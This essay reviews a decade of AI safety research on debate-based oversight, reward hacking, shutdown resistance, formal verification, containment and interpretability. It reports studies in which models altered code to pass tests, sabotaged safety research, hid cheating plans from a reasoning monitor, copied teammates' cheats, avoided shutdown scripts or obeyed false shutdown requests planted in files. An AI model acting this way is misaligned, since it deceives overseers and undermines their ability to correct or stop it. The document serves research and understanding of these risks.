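Training on human feedback also has a built-in weakness, because it teaches models to produce what people approve of. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of one of its models that had become extremely flattering (Gleave, 2025, *AI in 2025*). And people can't reliably compare answers they don't understand, which was the harder part of the problem in 2016.

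Researchers have tried to get around this by using AI to help with judging. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for flaws. Since 2022 companies have also trained models on feedback from other models that apply written principles, a method called Constitutional AI. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes this method as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement.

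For years, experiments found that debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but otherwise it didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people in total chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief about the technology. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of individual judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas questioning a single AI that argued for one answer didn't help.

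That is a real improvement, but guessing would have scored 50%. Accuracy reached 65.3% with the best method of combining several people's votes. For AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. It lowered the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could have been due to chance. Both models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so they had less room to improve than people did.

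Debate may be more useful in training than in judging single answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge only marked the answers, the model learned to fool it, so its marks rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the model also played a critic attacking each solution. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

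With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy then stayed close to its peak. Developers can't tell when to stop training on a task where nobody knows the right answers, so a method whose accuracy slowly falls after its peak is dangerous even if the peak is high. However, the critic needed a strict word limit. Without one, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length.

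*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports on an experiment with four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best, but every method worked less often as the supervised system got stronger. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank the methods for agents in everyday use.

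### Reward hacking, from Pong to teams of agents

Christiano and colleagues found reward hacking in their own experiments. In some tests, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons in place of people. When it made these comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies continued indefinitely.

By 2025 reward hacking affected commercial products. Gleave describes how OpenAI's coding agents, during the training of models meant for release, altered code so that it passed its tests without working properly. At Anthropic, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research, though nobody had trained it to. Punishing the behaviour can lead a model to hide it. In one experiment, a monitor read a model's written reasoning and penalised it for planning to cheat,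 and the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans.

The newest evidence concerns agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. It could submit correct code, report the fault, or break the instructions by writing code just to satisfy the faulty test. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' submissions.

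| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, with a note that passing the visible tests meant acceptance | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had checked it | 34% |

The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but other agents still copied them. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheats after three rounds from 30% to 12%. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

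Vaid's explanation is that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission to cheat, much as people break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. A simpler explanation is that agents saw working code in the record when every honest solution had failed. The experiments support both explanations, but Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Results also differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, though in another team's experiment an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than its OpenAI rival.

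Vaid cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but mostly for the definition, and takes the theory from social psychology. None of the 2016 authors took part. Companies also had a commercial reason to notice that their agents were faking test results, because customers won't pay for code that doesn't work. The agenda probably deserves credit for getting researchers to treat scattered oddities as one problem before it began to cost companies money, but the problem remains unsolved after ten years.

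### Corrigibility after the shutdown button

Research on corrigibility stayed theoretical for longer. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, a co-author of the original paper on corrigibility, showed that some standard learning methods don't teach an agent to avoid interruptions. A year later Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley published the off-switch game, in which a machine has an incentive to keep its off switch working.

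Suppose a robot has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to its owner, and only the owner knows which. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is 0. If it lets the owner decide, the owner allows the good plan and switches the robot off before the bad one, so the expected value is 5. The robot therefore gains by leaving its off switch alone. The argument fails if the robot becomes certain about what its owner wants, or if the owner makes too many mistakes. If the owner decided by tossing a coin, for example, the expected value would be 0 again.

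Open Philanthropy granted $5,555,550 over five years to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. It wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field, so corrigibility was only one of the subjects the grant funded.

Language models allowed researchers to test the theory. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models were told that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to accept shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction was given priority over "literally any other".

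The resistance is less alarming than it looks, because the models had been told to finish the task and nothing harmful depended on whether they stopped. When researchers at DeepMind later told three models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reasonably concludes that the result is weak evidence about whether a dangerous AI would resist.

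Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, used more realistic situations. They took recordings of agents at work on programming tasks, inserted a request to stop, and observed what the model did next. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, between 0.8% and 3.6% of responses failed to comply, depending on the type of task. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from their real operator. The researchers also ran some tests without this check, and others in which they hid a false request in a file that the agent was reading. These are the results for one set of tasks:

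| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Obeyed a false request, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

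Gemini appears very obedient, but almost anyone could stop it. The theorists of 2015 did not need to consider this problem because their agent had a stop button and always detected when someone pressed it. A language model receives its operator's orders as text, along with all its other text input.

Some models also refused to shut down after confirming that the request was real. One verified the request and asked for a delay because it had finished its work but not yet submitted it. This is a mild case of the old argument that an agent will resist shutdown in order to achieve its goal, though here the goal came from the user rather than from training. Biyani and colleagues point out that their method can't detect an agent that persuades its operator never to send a shutdown request. One of the main worries in 2015 was that an agent would prevent shutdown in this way.

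Work on a remedy also continues. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to have no preference between finishing early and finishing late. The training penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so the agent learns to choose between lengths at random while still doing its best within each. The paper reports that, in new environments, these agents were significantly less likely to accept a loss in order to influence when they would be shut down.

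"Corrigibility," the 2015 paper by MIRI and Armstrong, deserves more credit for later work on shutdown than the agendas do for later work on reward hacking. Others, including Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012, had already argued that most goals would give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. Even without the paper, companies would have tested whether their agents stop when told to. But "Corrigibility" introduced the less obvious requirement that an agent should neither prevent nor provoke a shutdown, and the researchers now trying to meet it start from that paper's statement of the problem.

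### Verification, containment and cheap proofs

Engineers could verify some software long before 2015, but they rarely did. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) attributes this to the expert work that each proof took. FLI granted Alex Aiken of Stanford $100,813 for *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems*. Aiken planned a system that would write programs for reasoning about probabilities, together with proofs that the programs obeyed the laws of probability. The project aimed to verify software that an AI might use, which is much easier than verifying what a learned system will do.

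In 2024 a group including Russell, Tegmark and Bengio proposed a framework for "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system will meet the specification if the model is right. These correspond closely to the assumptions φ, the requirements ψ and the theorem connecting them in the 2015 priorities. The same two obstacles therefore remain: the model or the specification may be wrong.

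Proofs, however, now take far less work to produce. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends with a team of AI agents, took a few weeks to obtain a machine-checked proof of a theorem from 1990 and design a chip based on it. The paper also cites a verified library of 91,000 lines on the gaps between prime numbers. It argues that verification used to slow projects down but now speeds them up, because AI produces far more work than people can check by reading.

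Now that proofs are easier to produce, the main bottleneck is specifying what to prove. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 38 studies on formally checking the plans of language-model agents. Models can translate instructions into grammatically correct formal rules, but the rules often mean something different from the instructions. For example, a model might turn an instruction not to send a document outside the company into a rule against attachments. The agent could then paste the whole text into an email, and a valid proof that it obeyed the rule wouldn't show that it had followed the instruction. Blocking unsafe steps one at a time also doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task safely.

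Even so, formal checks can help where people can state the danger clearly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an experiment by Ravichandran and colleagues on attacks that tricked language models into planning unsafe actions. Checking the plans cut the share of unsafe plans that systems carried out from over 92% to below 3%. A checked plan can still cause harm if a robot misreads its surroundings.

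Containment, which Russell and colleagues had listed under long-term security in 2015, became a practical problem in 2026 when AI agents left their test environments in several incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is one of the studies that followed. *Containment Verification* (2026) builds on the idea of formal guarantees, seeking ones that hold whether or not the AI is aligned. The incidents show that Russell and colleagues had identified a real problem but had not solved it, and that it arose before the superintelligence they had in mind.

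Verification research has a strong link to the 2015 priorities through Russell and Tegmark, who worked on both those priorities and the 2024 framework. The evidence is weakest on whether the later work would have happened without the 2015 priorities. Computer scientists have worked on program proofs since the 1960s, and AI companies built systems that write proofs largely because they wanted to do mathematics. MIRI left verification out of its agenda because it expected others to do the work anyway, and that prediction has held up well.

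### What the early lists missed

Amodei and colleagues wrote about cleaning robots, game-playing agents and speech recognisers. They didn't foresee that a single kind of system, trained mostly to predict text, would soon write code, give advice and operate other software. Several of their problems carried over to language models surprisingly well. Some of the most awkward new problems arise because a model receives its instructions, the material it works on and its tests all as text, so it can mistake one for another or recognise when it is being tested.

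Tests have become harder to trust because a model may notice that it is being tested. The longer survey of 2015 had asked whether people could study an AI in a simulated world without its noticing, but none of the main lists treated this as a priority. Biyani and colleagues used two other models to estimate the probability that each of their shutdown tests was an evaluation. The estimates were about 0.95 or higher for tests built from standard programming benchmarks. They were 0.79 for tests built from recordings of real developers, about the same as for genuine conversations. Realistic material evidently makes tests harder to recognise, although these estimates don't show what the model under test had noticed.

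Interpretability is the biggest omission. The 2016 agenda gave it one line among the neighbouring subjects. The "Shallow review" of technical AI safety, which sorts a year's papers and posts into about 70 lines of work, gives some idea of how far that changed by 2025:

| Line of work | Listed outputs |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding (splitting a model's internal activity into simpler features) | 44 |
| Reverse engineering of models | 33 |
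| Tests of whether models understand their own situation, including whether they are being tested | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 10 |
| Debate | 6 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 5 |

These figures are rough. The review's *Methodology* explains that language models filtered more than 3,000 links before the reviewers went through them by hand, and that this filtering caused systematic omissions. One researcher complained that three titles listed for his team's work, and a critique of it, didn't exist. The review grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, but the reviewers estimated that the field grew by around 20% a year, so most of the increase probably came from a more thorough search.

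More papers do not necessarily mean more progress. A paper on sparse coding may take a few months, while a new idea in agent foundations may take years. Google DeepMind scaled back some of its interpretability work even though the field had produced many papers.

Interpretability also complicates the test of shared authors. Chris Olah, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", became a leading interpretability researcher and later worked on the subject at Anthropic. Of the six authors' work, his has probably done the most to change which problems newcomers choose, but it was on a subject the agenda had left to others.
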